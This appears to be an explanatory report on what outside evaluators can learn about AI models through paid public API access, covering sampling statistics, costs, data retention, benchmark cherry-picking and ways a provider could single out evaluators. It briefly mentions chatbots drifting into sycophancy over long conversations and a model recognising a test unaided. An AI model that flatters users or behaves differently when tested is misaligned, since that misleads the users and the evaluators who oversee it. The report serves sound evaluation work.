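# What independent AI evaluation through ordinary public API access can establish

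## Buying access to an AI model: what the evaluator gets

Independent evaluation of an AI model is testing by a person or organization outside the company that made it. Most of these models are large language models, programs that take in text (often images too) and produce text, code or commands for other software. A developer trains the model and a provider runs it for customers. Often one company does both. OpenAI trains the GPT models and sells access to them, and Anthropic does the same with Claude, which Amazon and Google also offer through their cloud services.

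Some evaluators negotiate with a developer for early or unusually deep access. Others buy public access through an application programming interface (API), which lets one computer program send requests to another. Public API access is the provider's standard product, sold on standard terms. Anyone who can open an account and pay the list price can send test questions to the model, so an evaluator can start without asking the developer. But the evaluator can only use the model and does not receive a copy of it, and most of the method's difficulties come from that.

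### One request, from key to bill

An evaluator who opens an account gets a key, a secret string of characters sent with every request to identify the account. Each request is a short block of structured text. According to Anthropic's reference page *Create a Message*, it must include the name of a model, the messages to answer, and a maximum length for the reply. The model name selects an endpoint, one address at which one provider serves one named model. Some names end in a date and refer to a snapshot, a version the provider says will not change.

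Most evaluators will also want a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that give the model a role or task. In OpenAI's API, these instructions take precedence over the user's text, according to OpenAI's *Create a model response*. The API customer writes the system prompt, whereas in a consumer chat app the company behind the app writes it, so a result from the API may not hold for the app of the same name. Anthropic's API also lets the evaluator supply the whole conversation with each request, and so invent earlier turns, including the model's. This is useful for testing how a model behaves after, say, twenty turns of pressure from a user.

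The provider may screen a request with a safeguard classifier, a program separate from the model, before returning an answer. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk and can hold back a reply while it runs further checks. If the request fails those checks, the evaluator receives no text.

Then the model goes to work. Software cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that training has set, determine a score z for every token that could come next. The software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure until the reply ends. A setting called the temperature, T, governs the draw:

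p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here p_i is the probability of drawing token i. If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 80% and 20% at T = 1, these become 94% and 6% at T = 0.5, and 67% and 33% at T = 2. As T approaches 0, the probability of drawing the more likely token approaches 100%.

An evaluator who wants repeatable answers would set the temperature to 0, but the setting is disappearing from the leading APIs. Anthropic removed it in the version dated October 21, 2026, according to its *API versions*. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells customers to omit it whenever the model reasons before answering, and customers cannot turn off reasoning in GPT-6 Astra. Evaluators can still set how much effort the model puts into a reply, from low to maximum. Without the temperature setting, the same question can get different answers on different tries, so a single try is weak evidence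 of how the model usually responds.

The API returns the text with the model's name, the reason the reply stopped, sometimes the category of a refusal, and the number of input and output tokens, which determines the price. OpenAI's product page for GPT-6 Astra lists $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those rates, a 2,000-token prompt with a 500-token answer costs 4.5 cents, or half that if the evaluator can wait for batch processing. Reasoning is billed as output, so a hard problem with a one-word answer can cost far more.

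### The comparison with a shop purchase

Some consumer organizations anonymously buy the products they test, because a manufacturer who knows of a test can prepare for it. Stiftung Warentest, a foundation that the German parliament set up in 1964, buys its samples this way in shops. Consumer Reports' *Research & Testing* describes the same practice in the United States, where the organization pays full retail price and accepts no free samples. The Local's *Firms 'tweak formulas temporarily for ratings'* (2012) reports Stiftung Warentest's complaint that some makers of detergent and food improved their formulas before a test and changed them back afterwards. After similar worries about orange juice, the foundation began announcing only that it would test juices, without naming the kind. The AI benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis also keeps anonymous test accounts, according to its *Language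 Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*.

Buying API access imitates the shop purchase, with four differences.

An evaluator who buys API access gets the text that the model returns, while the model stays on the provider's machines. The provider's software adds the model name to each reply, so the name does not prove which model produced the text. A laboratory testing a detergent, by contrast, can analyze the contents of the bottle, keep half, and send some to a second laboratory if the manufacturer disputes the result. Evaluators can do more with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for download, because they can run a copy and compare its output with the API's.

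An API provider receives every test question, unlike a manufacturer whose product is bought in a shop and tested out of its sight. By default, OpenAI keeps logs that can contain prompts and responses for up to 30 days, and customers need its approval to opt out. Under Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the default is to keep no conversation content, but 30 days' retention is required for the Claude Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic may also keep flagged exchanges for up to two years. Both companies promise not to train on API data without the customer's consent, but an outsider can't check this, and a model trained on the test questions would score well because it had already seen them. An anonymous account hides the evaluator's identity but not the questions, so a secret test set stays secret from the provider only until its first use. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) warned in *Black-Box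 Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that developers who know the tests can adjust a model's output on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

After an evaluator tests a model, the provider may change it or stop selling it. Snapshots are supposed to give API customers a stable version, but OpenAI lists only one for GPT-6 Astra, under a name without a date, and even dated snapshots are eventually withdrawn. OpenAI has announced that it will shut down gpt-5.1-2025-11-13 on April 1, 2027. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists April 14, 2026 as the notice date for Claude Sonnet 4 and June 15 as its retirement date, which left two months to repeat an experiment on that model through Anthropic's API. Models can also change while they are still on sale. Anthropic's *Release notes* for November 3, 2026 state that text from three existing models now carries a watermark, a pattern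 meant to make machine-written text detectable. The watermark may well have no effect on test scores, but anyone who tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in October tested a slightly different product from the one sold since the change.

An API customer accepts a contract with a usage policy, and an evaluator's prompts probing for dangerous behavior can look just like misuse. When an organization's requests to GPT-5 repeatedly reach high risk thresholds, OpenAI sends a warning, and if they continue, usually past seven days, it cuts off access to the model. Some customers can get different terms. OpenAI offers a less restricted service to eligible life-science customers, and the request format in its *Create a model response* has a field for cybersecurity access programs, with "standard" as one of the values. An evaluator who joins such a program may learn more, but is no longer testing with the access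 that any customer can buy.

### Other kinds of access

Casper and colleagues took the usual terms for access from software security. With black-box access, an evaluator chooses the inputs and sees the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal values, such as token probabilities. White-box access gives the evaluator full access to the model, including its weights and activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer), and allows the evaluator to retrain it. Casper and colleagues add a fourth kind, outside-the-box access, which covers documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results. An ordinary API purchase gives black-box access, or limited grey-box access if the provider returns token probabilities.

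Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose a finer scheme in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They focus on what an outsider needs to find out whether a model could, for instance, help someone carry out a cyberattack. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for such evaluators but doesn't define it. Charnock and colleagues therefore separate access to the model, information about the model, and time, and combine them into access levels AL1 to AL3, each of which includes the one before. The boundaries are partly a matter of taste. For example, they count fine-tuning (further training) on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues reserve it for white-box. The table compares public API access with the three levels.

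| Access | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the developer discloses | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public API | Query the product on sale, with its safeguards on | Whatever it tells the public | From release until withdrawal |
| AL1 (black-box) | Query it before release, query versions without safety training, read its reasoning, switch classifiers off | System prompt, safety measures, outline of training topics, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
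| AL2 (grey-box) | Fine-tune it without filters, change how the software draws tokens, see token probabilities and classifier responses | Internal test methods and deployment settings | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 (white-box) | See and change internal states, fine-tune with a custom objective, inspect the classifiers directly | Detailed breakdown of training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

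Charnock and colleagues believe the levels match three standards in the European code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. They concede that the code can be read in other ways. AL3 was largely hypothetical when they wrote because, by their account, no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box methods on a closed model.

For readers of evaluation reports, the important difference is between the top two rows. Both count as black-box access, but an AL1 evaluator can turn off the classifiers and query a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse, while a customer can't do either. Charnock and colleagues therefore place testing of the commercial product below AL1, as no external access before deployment. They object that such testing comes too late to influence the release decision, that guardrails can hide the model's capabilities, and that rate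 limits (caps on requests per minute) may keep an evaluator from collecting enough answers for a statistically significant result.

The point about guardrails is right for the question they ask, but not when the question is what customers can get out of the product. The guardrails are then part of what is being tested, and an evaluator who switched them off would be measuring something that is not for sale. Whether the point about rate limits holds depends on the test. OpenAI's lowest listed tier for GPT-6 Astra allows 5,000 requests and a million tokens a minute. The token limit allows roughly 400 requests of the size priced above, at a cost of $18 a minute, so an evaluator asking short questions will probably run out of money before the rate limits become a problem. Customers can also have more time than invited evaluators. Charnock and colleagues note that external evaluators of Claude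 Sonnet 4.5 had a week at most.

### What an evaluator may want to claim

How much access an evaluator needs depends on the claim they hope to make. For example, the claim might be about exploits, which are programs that use a software flaw to break into a computer.

The weakest claim an evaluator can make is that a behavior occurred, for example that the model wrote a working exploit in response to a certain prompt on a certain date. One transcript and the working exploit are enough to support this, provided the response came from the advertised model. To claim how often the behavior occurs, for example in 3% of such requests, the evaluator needs many responses and some reason to think the test prompts resemble the requests that matter.

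Showing that the model never writes exploits is much harder. Even after a thousand failed attempts, the next prompt might succeed, and Casper and colleagues argue that the range of possible inputs is too vast for anyone to understand a system completely from its inputs and outputs alone.

People worried about dangerous capabilities want to know the most a model could do, which here means the hardest exploit it could produce with the best prompting, suitable tools and no safeguards. A success through a purchased account shows that the model can do at least that much, but a failure may be due to a classifier or a clumsy prompt rather than a lack of ability.

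Last, an evaluator may want to explain the behavior. If the model produces no exploit, it may lack the skill, training may have taught it to decline, or a filter may have stopped the request before it reached the model. Casper and colleagues point out that black-box access does not let an auditor study the filters separately from the rest of the system. Sometimes the provider attaches a refusal category to the reply, but the evaluator has to trust that the category is accurate.

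## Whether evaluators get the same product as other customers

Each of these claims depends on the evaluator having tested the model that customers use. In April 2025, two prominent test scores turned out to come from model versions that customers could not buy.

### Two launches in April 2025

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. LMArena, which runs the site, turns the votes into ratings. A model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of the time. When Meta launched Llama 4, it advertised a rating of 1417 for one of the models, Maverick, which put it in second place. In the launch text, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduced in *Llama 4*, Meta attributed that rating to an "experimental chat version".

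Testers soon found that Maverick behaved differently on Chatbot Arena than on other platforms, even with Meta's recommended system prompt, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. Maverick fell from second place to fifth with LMArena's style correction, which is meant to separate the content of an answer from its formatting. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was customized to please human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). Because Meta had published the weights of the ordinary Maverick, LMArena could add that version itself. It ranked 32nd, below GPT-4o and several other months-old models, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

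The other case was OpenAI's reasoning model o3. ARC Prize is a nonprofit that tests models on puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that a preview of o3, tested in December 2024, solved 75.7% of the tasks within a $10,000 cost limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI released o3 the following April. On the same benchmark, ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives the released model 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At high effort, the model answered only 37 of the 100 tasks, 82% of them correctly. ARC Prize kept that result off its leaderboard because the answers that came back first were more often right. The full score could have been anywhere from about 30% to 93%, depending on the missing answers.

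OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the preview, tuned for chat and with less computation available per question. OpenAI had also trained the preview on public ARC-AGI-1 tasks.

A second test of o3 is harder to interpret. In December, OpenAI said that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems written by the research institute Epoch AI. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reports that the released model scored about 10% in Epoch AI's own test. But BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports that OpenAI's December chart also included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's. Epoch AI also used a newer release of the problems and probably a different setup. The change of model may therefore explain only part of the gap.

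An evaluator with an ordinary account could not have made either mistake, because neither version was available to customers. But such an evaluator has to wait for the release, and by then the press has usually reported the developer's own numbers.

### Choosing the best of many variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 unreleased Meta models on Chatbot Arena in March 2025, or 43 including the separate leaderboard for images. A developer could test several variants at once, publish the best score and withdraw the others, and nothing guaranteed that the version on the leaderboard was the one behind the public API. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

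Picking the best score is a problem because part of every score is luck. Suppose that a developer submits N copies of one model with a true rating R, and that the votes measure each copy with a random error of standard deviation σ. The highest of the N ratings will then on average be

E[best of N] = R + σ · m_N

where m_N is the average maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two copies, 1.54 for ten and about 2 for 27. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which got ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked in between. The margins of error were around 21 points either way. If those are 95% intervals, σ is about 11, and the luckiest of 27 identical copies would gain some 20 points.

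LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the two copies' margins of error overlap, so the difference between their scores is statistical noise. This is true, but a developer who keeps the best of many scores benefits from that noise. LMArena's better argument is that new votes keep arriving after the release, so the advantage from luck shrinks. The size of the gain is still unsettled. LMArena puts it at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The simulations by Singh and colleagues suggest much more, but their text gives about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. LMArena also points out that the simulated result depends on a spread between variants that the researchers chose.

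Different versions of a model can also differ in quality. Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, and new votes will not remove a gain that comes from picking the version people prefer. LMArena sees nothing wrong with this because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Customers benefit if the developer then sells the version it picked, but Meta did not do this with Maverick.

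LMArena also denies favoring large companies. It says that any developer may test variants, that its rules have been public since March 2024, and that it publishes scores only for publicly available models. Willison found an early version of this reply disappointing because it didn't address cherry-picking. As a remedy, LMArena promised that if a developer has tested more than ten models in parallel, it will treat the rating as provisional until 2,000 new votes have come in after the release.

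### How a provider could single out an evaluator

Buying the released product avoids special test versions only if the provider treats the evaluator's account like any other. The integrity terms that Artificial Analysis sets for the providers it ranks list the account, API key, IP address, request headers, payloads and traffic pattern as ways a provider could recognize the evaluator's traffic.

A provider that knows which account or key belongs to the evaluator needs only a lookup table to recognize its requests. The requests also carry other clues. The IP address shows which network a request came from, the headers can reveal the software that sent it, and the payload holds its content, including the question. Traffic patterns can also give an evaluator away. Artificial Analysis runs its speed tests every six hours from a Google data center region that it names publicly, with prompts of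 about 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens. A provider could probably spot that pattern without knowing the account. In some cases the provider already knows the key, because Artificial Analysis also uses keys that providers supply for benchmarking.

A provider could improve its ranking without swapping the model. It could send the evaluator's requests to reserved hardware, or process them in smaller batches so that each finishes sooner. It could also save money by serving ordinary customers a quantized version, whose weights are stored with less numerical precision, while giving the evaluator the more precise one. The integrity terms forbid all of this. They allow performance features such as caching, which reuses earlier work on repeated text, if every customer can have them on the same terms.

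To check whether it gets the same product as other customers, Artificial Analysis sends identical requests to the same endpoint from its main account and from independent test accounts, which it creates and uses as an ordinary developer would. If the results differ materially, it investigates before drawing conclusions, which is sensible because a busy server or chance variation in the answers could also cause the difference. Providers must confirm on request which model version, precision and context length (the amount of text the model can take in) they are serving. If Artificial Analysis reasonably suspects special treatment, it can withhold the measurements, publish new ones from an ordinary account, suspend the provider from all its leaderboards, or publicly disclose what happened.

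Matching results are good evidence that the provider does not favor the main account by name, but weaker evidence that it ignores other signs of an evaluator. If both accounts send requests from the same network, a provider that identifies evaluators by IP address will favor both. A provider that recognizes the questions will always favor both, because a fair comparison between accounts requires identical payloads. The check alone therefore cannot detect favoritism based on the questions.

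Evaluators could reduce uncertainty about whether they get the same product as other customers by sending new questions of similar difficulty from an account with no visible link to them. Much better answers to the familiar questions would indicate a problem, but the cause might be that the model had been trained on those questions. Statistical tests of model identity are also limited because they can only examine the answers the evaluator receives. A model may also recognize a test without any help from the provider, and changing accounts would not reveal that.

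There seems to be no well-documented public case of a provider recognizing a paying evaluator and secretly serving it something better. Artificial Analysis reserves the right to name offenders but names none in its terms or methodology. Maverick comes closest, but Meta submitted the special version itself and mentioned it in the announcement. The lack of cases is only mildly reassuring, because a provider that chose when to give special treatment based on the questions would be the hardest to catch.

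Even a firm with anonymous accounts does not buy everything it tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that it helped Anthropic evaluate Claude Fable 5 before the launch on June 9, 2026, and it published a score that day. A reader who wants to know what customers get needs to know whether a score came from a pre-launch arrangement with the developer or from a later purchase.

### What happens to the questions

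A provider can recognize only questions it has seen, and testing is one way it sees them. On Chatbot Arena, a developer that serves its own model through an API receives every prompt sent to that model. Singh and colleagues raised their share of the site's prompts from 5.9% to 19.4% by running three model variants instead of one.

They also tested how much training on such prompts helps a model. When they increased the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena objects that the result does not carry over to ratings based on human votes, because ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as judge. The experiment still shows how much a model's score on a test can rise after training on similar material.

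A contract can also lead to contamination, the presence of test material in training data. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI paid for and owns 300 FrontierMath problems and has access to the solutions for all but 50, for which it was to receive only the questions. This doesn't show that OpenAI trained on any of the problems, but an outsider who tests an OpenAI model on the other 250 cannot rule it out.

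ARC Prize divides its tasks by who can see them. Anyone can download the public tasks. The fully private tasks are for its competition, in which the best 2025 entry scored 24% on the second version of the benchmark, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). ARC Prize tests commercial models through their APIs on a third set, which it calls "semi-private" because some of the tasks may leak over time. Before sending these tasks to a provider, it requires a zero data retention agreement, under which the provider does not keep the prompts and answers.

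That requirement conflicted with a rule Anthropic introduced in June 2026. Under *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, customers who previously had zero retention had to accept 30-day retention to use Claude Fable 5 or similarly capable models. Anthropic said it needed this because some misuse is visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt until one works. By default no employee can read the stored conversations, and a permanent log records each time a reviewer opens one. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize nevertheless declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5, but said it would publish results if it could test without handing over the questions.

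The dispute appears to have been settled. At the start of September, after complaints from business customers, Anthropic announced a system that stores the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account. Until that system is ready, eligible customers get zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The original rule had led companies such as Microsoft to restrict internal use (Willing 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*). ARC Prize's *Results* now lists Fable 5 at 98.5% on the first version of the benchmark and 89.2% on the second, with no score on the third. The list does not give the test date or the retention terms, so the listing is probably linked to Anthropic's policy change, but this is unconfirmed.

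An evaluator cannot sign a retention agreement anonymously. ARC Prize's agreement gives it a promise about how the provider will retain its questions, but also tells the provider whose traffic to expect. An evaluator with enough questions could send the ones it needs to keep private under an agreement, and send others it is willing to expose through an anonymous account.

ARC Prize also looks for signs of leakage by comparing scores on public and semi-private tasks. Developers can train on the public tasks, so if the gap between the two scores narrows, the semi-private tasks may have leaked too. This check works poorly once models solve nearly every task, because there is hardly any gap left to measure. Ten entries in ARC Prize's results list now score 98.5% on the first version of the benchmark. ARC Prize's other defense is to release a new version roughly once a year.

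Keeping test questions secret does not stop a developer from training on the same type of puzzle. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, when the previous record was 7.8%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed the model after the puzzle format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor and did about as well as Fable 5. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that the results do not rule out a broader gain in reasoning. Ning's test does not show what Anthropic trained on, so it cannot settle the question.

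### The API and the chat app

Even an evaluator who gets the same product as other API customers may not have tested what most people use. A chat app has its own system prompt, and it may also add notes from the user's earlier conversations (its memory), search the web, choose which model answers, and apply safety checks that the API lacks. ARC Prize, by contrast, leaves web search off in its API tests because a search could leak its tasks.

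Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Black Box*, tested whether health chatbots answer different people differently. They invented users who differed in location, browsing context, beliefs and social circumstances, and turned questionnaires about subjects such as vaccination into multi-turn conversations. The chatbots gave stable answers to simple factual questions, and only as a conversation went on did they tend toward sycophancy, or agreeing with the user instead of correcting them.

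The researchers could not determine why answers differed, because the apps did not disclose whether they used location, cookies, account history or subscription type, and there was no reliable way to reset a session to a clean state. API tests are easier to standardize, but Gorijavolu and colleagues warn that they may miss behavior that depends on memory, routing, cookies or the app's own safety layers. They give no figures for how much the app and API differ.

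When Claude Fable 5 launched, Anthropic's own apps and its API handled flagged prompts differently. If a safeguard classifier flagged a prompt in the apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered automatically. Through the API, the customer got a refusal unless they had switched on a fallback. An evaluator using the API could therefore be refused on a prompt that an app user would get answered.

The software around a model can also change its score a great deal. ARC Prize measured 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the third version of its benchmark. OpenAI then reported that, with a newer API and two additional settings, the same model beat Opus 5's 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Both setups used an API rather than an app, but an app's developer chooses such settings for its users, so an evaluator who keeps the API defaults may underestimate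 how well the model performs for them. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, considers general-purpose settings fair if they are available to all API users and the evaluator reports them along with the cost. ARC Prize now publishes separate results for a minimal setup that is the same for every provider and for one that uses the provider's own tools.

An evaluator can imitate part of an app through the API by adding a similar system prompt, a search tool and invented memories, but can't reproduce undisclosed routing and safety layers. Someone who wants to know what patients read when they ask about chest pain would have to test the app itself. Gorijavolu and colleagues found that terms of service, rate limits and bot detection hinder such testing on a large scale.

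## What a sample of answers can prove, and how price and rate limits cap it

Even if the evaluator has bought the same product as everyone else, each answer is one random draw from everything the model might have written. A single draw can show that a behavior is possible. Showing that the behavior is rare takes many draws, and no number of draws can show that it never happens.

### Showing that a behavior can occur

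A single working exploit proves that a model can write one, even if the model later refuses. The evaluator has to run the exploit, because a program can look convincing and fail. They also need a full record, including the system prompt, every turn, the settings, the date and the model name. A screenshot of the last answer proves very little, because the customer may have invented the earlier turns. RockCyber's *AI Red Team Evaluation Methods* (2026) makes this complaint about much commercial red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave). A screenshot of a successful jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's safety training, shows only that one prompt worked once under unrecorded conditions.

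Another evaluator should be able to send the same request and see the behavior again. Because answers are random, that may take several tries. Suppose a prompt produces an exploit in 3 of 20 attempts, or 15%. If that is the true rate, a second evaluator who tries five times has a 44% chance of seeing no exploit, so five failures would not refute the original finding. Reports should therefore give the number of attempts as well as successes.

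The effort needed to elicit a behavior also matters. A prompt that worked on the first try is more worrying than one that took a specialist three weeks to find, though both show that the behavior is possible. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine national governments and the European Union, recommends in *Best Practice*, its guidance for outside evaluators, that they record every revision of a prompt, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

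### The margin of error and the rule of three

To estimate how often a behavior occurs, an evaluator sends n prompts and calculates the fraction p of answers that show it. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the rate in a sample and the true rate. In about 95% of samples, the true rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate, a distance called the margin of error. If 30 answers in 1,000 contain an exploit, the measured rate is 3% and the margin is 1.1 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 1.9% and 4.1%. Halving the margin would take four times as many answers.

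Comparing two models takes even more answers. If both score around 50% and each gets its own questions, the evaluator needs about 2,100 questions per model for a margin of three points on the difference. Giving both models the same questions usually reduces that number, because a hard question tends to lower both scores.

The formula breaks down when the behavior never appears. With p = 0 it gives a margin of zero, as if a handful of clean answers proved perfect safety. A better approach is to ask how high the true rate could be without the evaluator noticing. If the true rate is p, the probability that n independent answers are all clean is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

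(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives a 95% upper bound, which is a ceiling on the plausible rate. The true rate may be far lower, or zero.

After 3,000 clean answers, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. At that rate, a popular model used a million times a day could still fail 1,000 times a day. The evaluator needs about 3 million clean answers to lower the bound to one in a million, which would still allow one failure a day.

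An attacker who can retry benefits from the same arithmetic. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 3,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, provided the provider doesn't close the account first.

All this assumes that the evaluator recognizes a bad answer. People can't read 3 million answers, so another language model usually grades them. If the grader catches only 80% of failures, the bound rises from 3/n to 3.75/n. The International Network recommends checking automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample. For very rare behavior, such a sample will contain hardly any failures, so it would help to plant some known failures and count how many the grader catches.

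Token probabilities can reveal some rare behavior without waiting for it to appear, but developers often withhold them.

### Which prompts the bound covers

An evaluator who sends 3,000 English chemistry questions and sees no failures can bound the failure rate for questions of that kind. The result provides little evidence about how often the model fails in Portuguese, forty turns into an argument, or when it can run commands on a computer.

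The calculation of 1,000 failures a day assumes that the test prompts resemble the million real ones, and this is its weakest step. A provider that keeps its customers' prompts could sample them at random, but an outsider has to guess what customers ask or use conversations people have made public. Red-teaming prompts resemble ordinary traffic even less, because testers choose the ones that look likely to work. Their success rate probably overstates how often ordinary users get a harmful answer, and may understate how often a more skilled attacker could get one.

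Sending the same prompt many times does not solve the problem. Suppose the evaluator writes 30 prompts and sends each one 100 times. The 3,000 answers say a lot about those 30 prompts, but much less about a thirty-first. Survey statisticians handle this with an effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of repeats per prompt and ρ measures how similar the answers to one prompt are, from 0 (no more alike than answers to different prompts) to 1 (all the same). With m = 100 and ρ = 0.5, the 3,000 answers count as about 59 independent ones, and the rule of three gives a bound of roughly 5% instead of 0.1%. With ρ = 1, the bound is 10%. If every answer is clean, the evaluator can't estimate ρ, because there is no variation to measure. Sending 3,000 different prompts once each is therefore a better way to bound the rate across many kinds of request. Even these may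 not be independent if someone produced them by changing a few words in a template.

Repeating a prompt can show how reliably it works, because even a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee the same answer. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt 1,000 times to an open-weight Qwen model at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, all starting with the same 102 tokens.

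The cause was rounding. Computers store decimal numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. To save time, a server processes several customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order of addition. If two tokens have almost equal scores, this difference can change which one comes first, and the rest of the answer then changes too. When He and colleagues rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were identical. An API customer can't make that change or control how busy the server is, so getting a different answer to the same question a day later is poor evidence that the provider has changed the model.

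### What the answers cost

In late 2026 the leading models cost less than they did a few months earlier. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a fifth less than Fable 5.1. OpenAI's *Compare models* lists the same prices for the company's most capable model, and $2 and $10 for its everyday one. A 2,000-token prompt with a 500-token answer therefore costs 3.6 cents at the higher prices and 0.9 cents at the lower.

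The table shows the cost, at those prices, of collecting as many answers as the rule of three requires if every answer is clean. The times assume 400 requests a minute, about the most that a limit of a million tokens a minute allows for requests of this size.

| Upper bound on the failure rate | Clean answers needed | Cost, top model | Cost, everyday model | Time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $11 | $2.70 | Under 1 minute |
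| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $108 | $27 | 8 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $1,080 | $270 | 75 minutes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $10,800 | $2,700 | 12.5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | $108,000 | $27,000 | 5.2 days |

Batch processing can halve such costs at OpenAI, and Anthropic offers the same discount on Claude Mythos 5.1. Reasoning raises costs. If the top model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before a 500-token answer, the price of the request rises from 3.6 cents to about 24 cents, and the total in the last row of the table rises from $108,000 to more than $700,000.

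Agent tests, in which the model works through a long task with tools, are even more expensive. The software usually sends the whole record of the work back to the model at every step. If a run has 100 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens to the record, 500 of them written by the model, the model processes about 10 million input tokens in total, most of them repeats. At the top model's list prices, the run costs about $83. Caching, which makes repeated text cheaper, cuts this to about $8. A benchmark of 300 such tasks with five attempts each would cost about $12,000, or $124,000 if the evaluator's software didn't use caching.

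Published costs for agent testing are in the same range. For the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Sayash Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. That is less than $2 a run, but the prices are a year old and many of the models were much cheaper than the current leaders.

A small evaluator with $5,000 could collect about 139,000 short answers from a top model. If none were failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about one in 46,000. The same budget would cover 625 of the $8 agent runs, and if none failed, the bound would be about one in 200. Splitting those runs among ten models would leave 62 for each and raise the bound to about one in 20. So a small evaluator can find common failures in agents and moderately rare ones in short answers, but can't show that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 tasks. Showing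 that for one model and one kind of task would cost $240,000 at $8 a run.

The International Network acknowledges that outside evaluators are often short of resources and have to balance statistical power (the chance of detecting a real effect) against their budget. In its view, whether cheaper, cut-down evaluations count as good practice is an open research question.

### Rate limits and spending caps

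At 50 requests a minute, 3 million requests take 42 days. OpenAI now gives its lowest tier 5,000 requests a minute for GPT-6 Astra. An earlier version of OpenAI's page for the model listed 500 for the lowest paid tier. At the current request limit, 3 million requests would take ten hours if there were no token limit.

But the token limit can bring the rate back down to 50 a minute. According to OpenAI's guide to rate limits, each request counts as the larger of its estimated number of tokens and the maximum reply length the customer has set. An evaluator who allows 20,000 tokens for reasoning on every request therefore uses up a limit of a million tokens after 50 requests, even if the model answers each one in a sentence. Charnock and colleagues' worry that rate limits may prevent statistically significant results thus applies more to long reasoning and agent tests than to short questions.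 Setting a lower maximum helps, but setting it too low cuts answers short and makes the model look worse than it is.

Other rules can slow an evaluator down. OpenAI applies its limits to the whole organization, so extra API keys don't raise them. Failed requests count toward the limit. Once traffic reaches a million input tokens a minute, OpenAI advises customers to increase it by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. Batch jobs have a separate limit on queued input tokens. For GPT-6 Astra, this is 3 million tokens in the lowest tier, enough for 1,500 prompts of the size priced above, and 15 billion in the highest, enough for all 3 million prompts at once.

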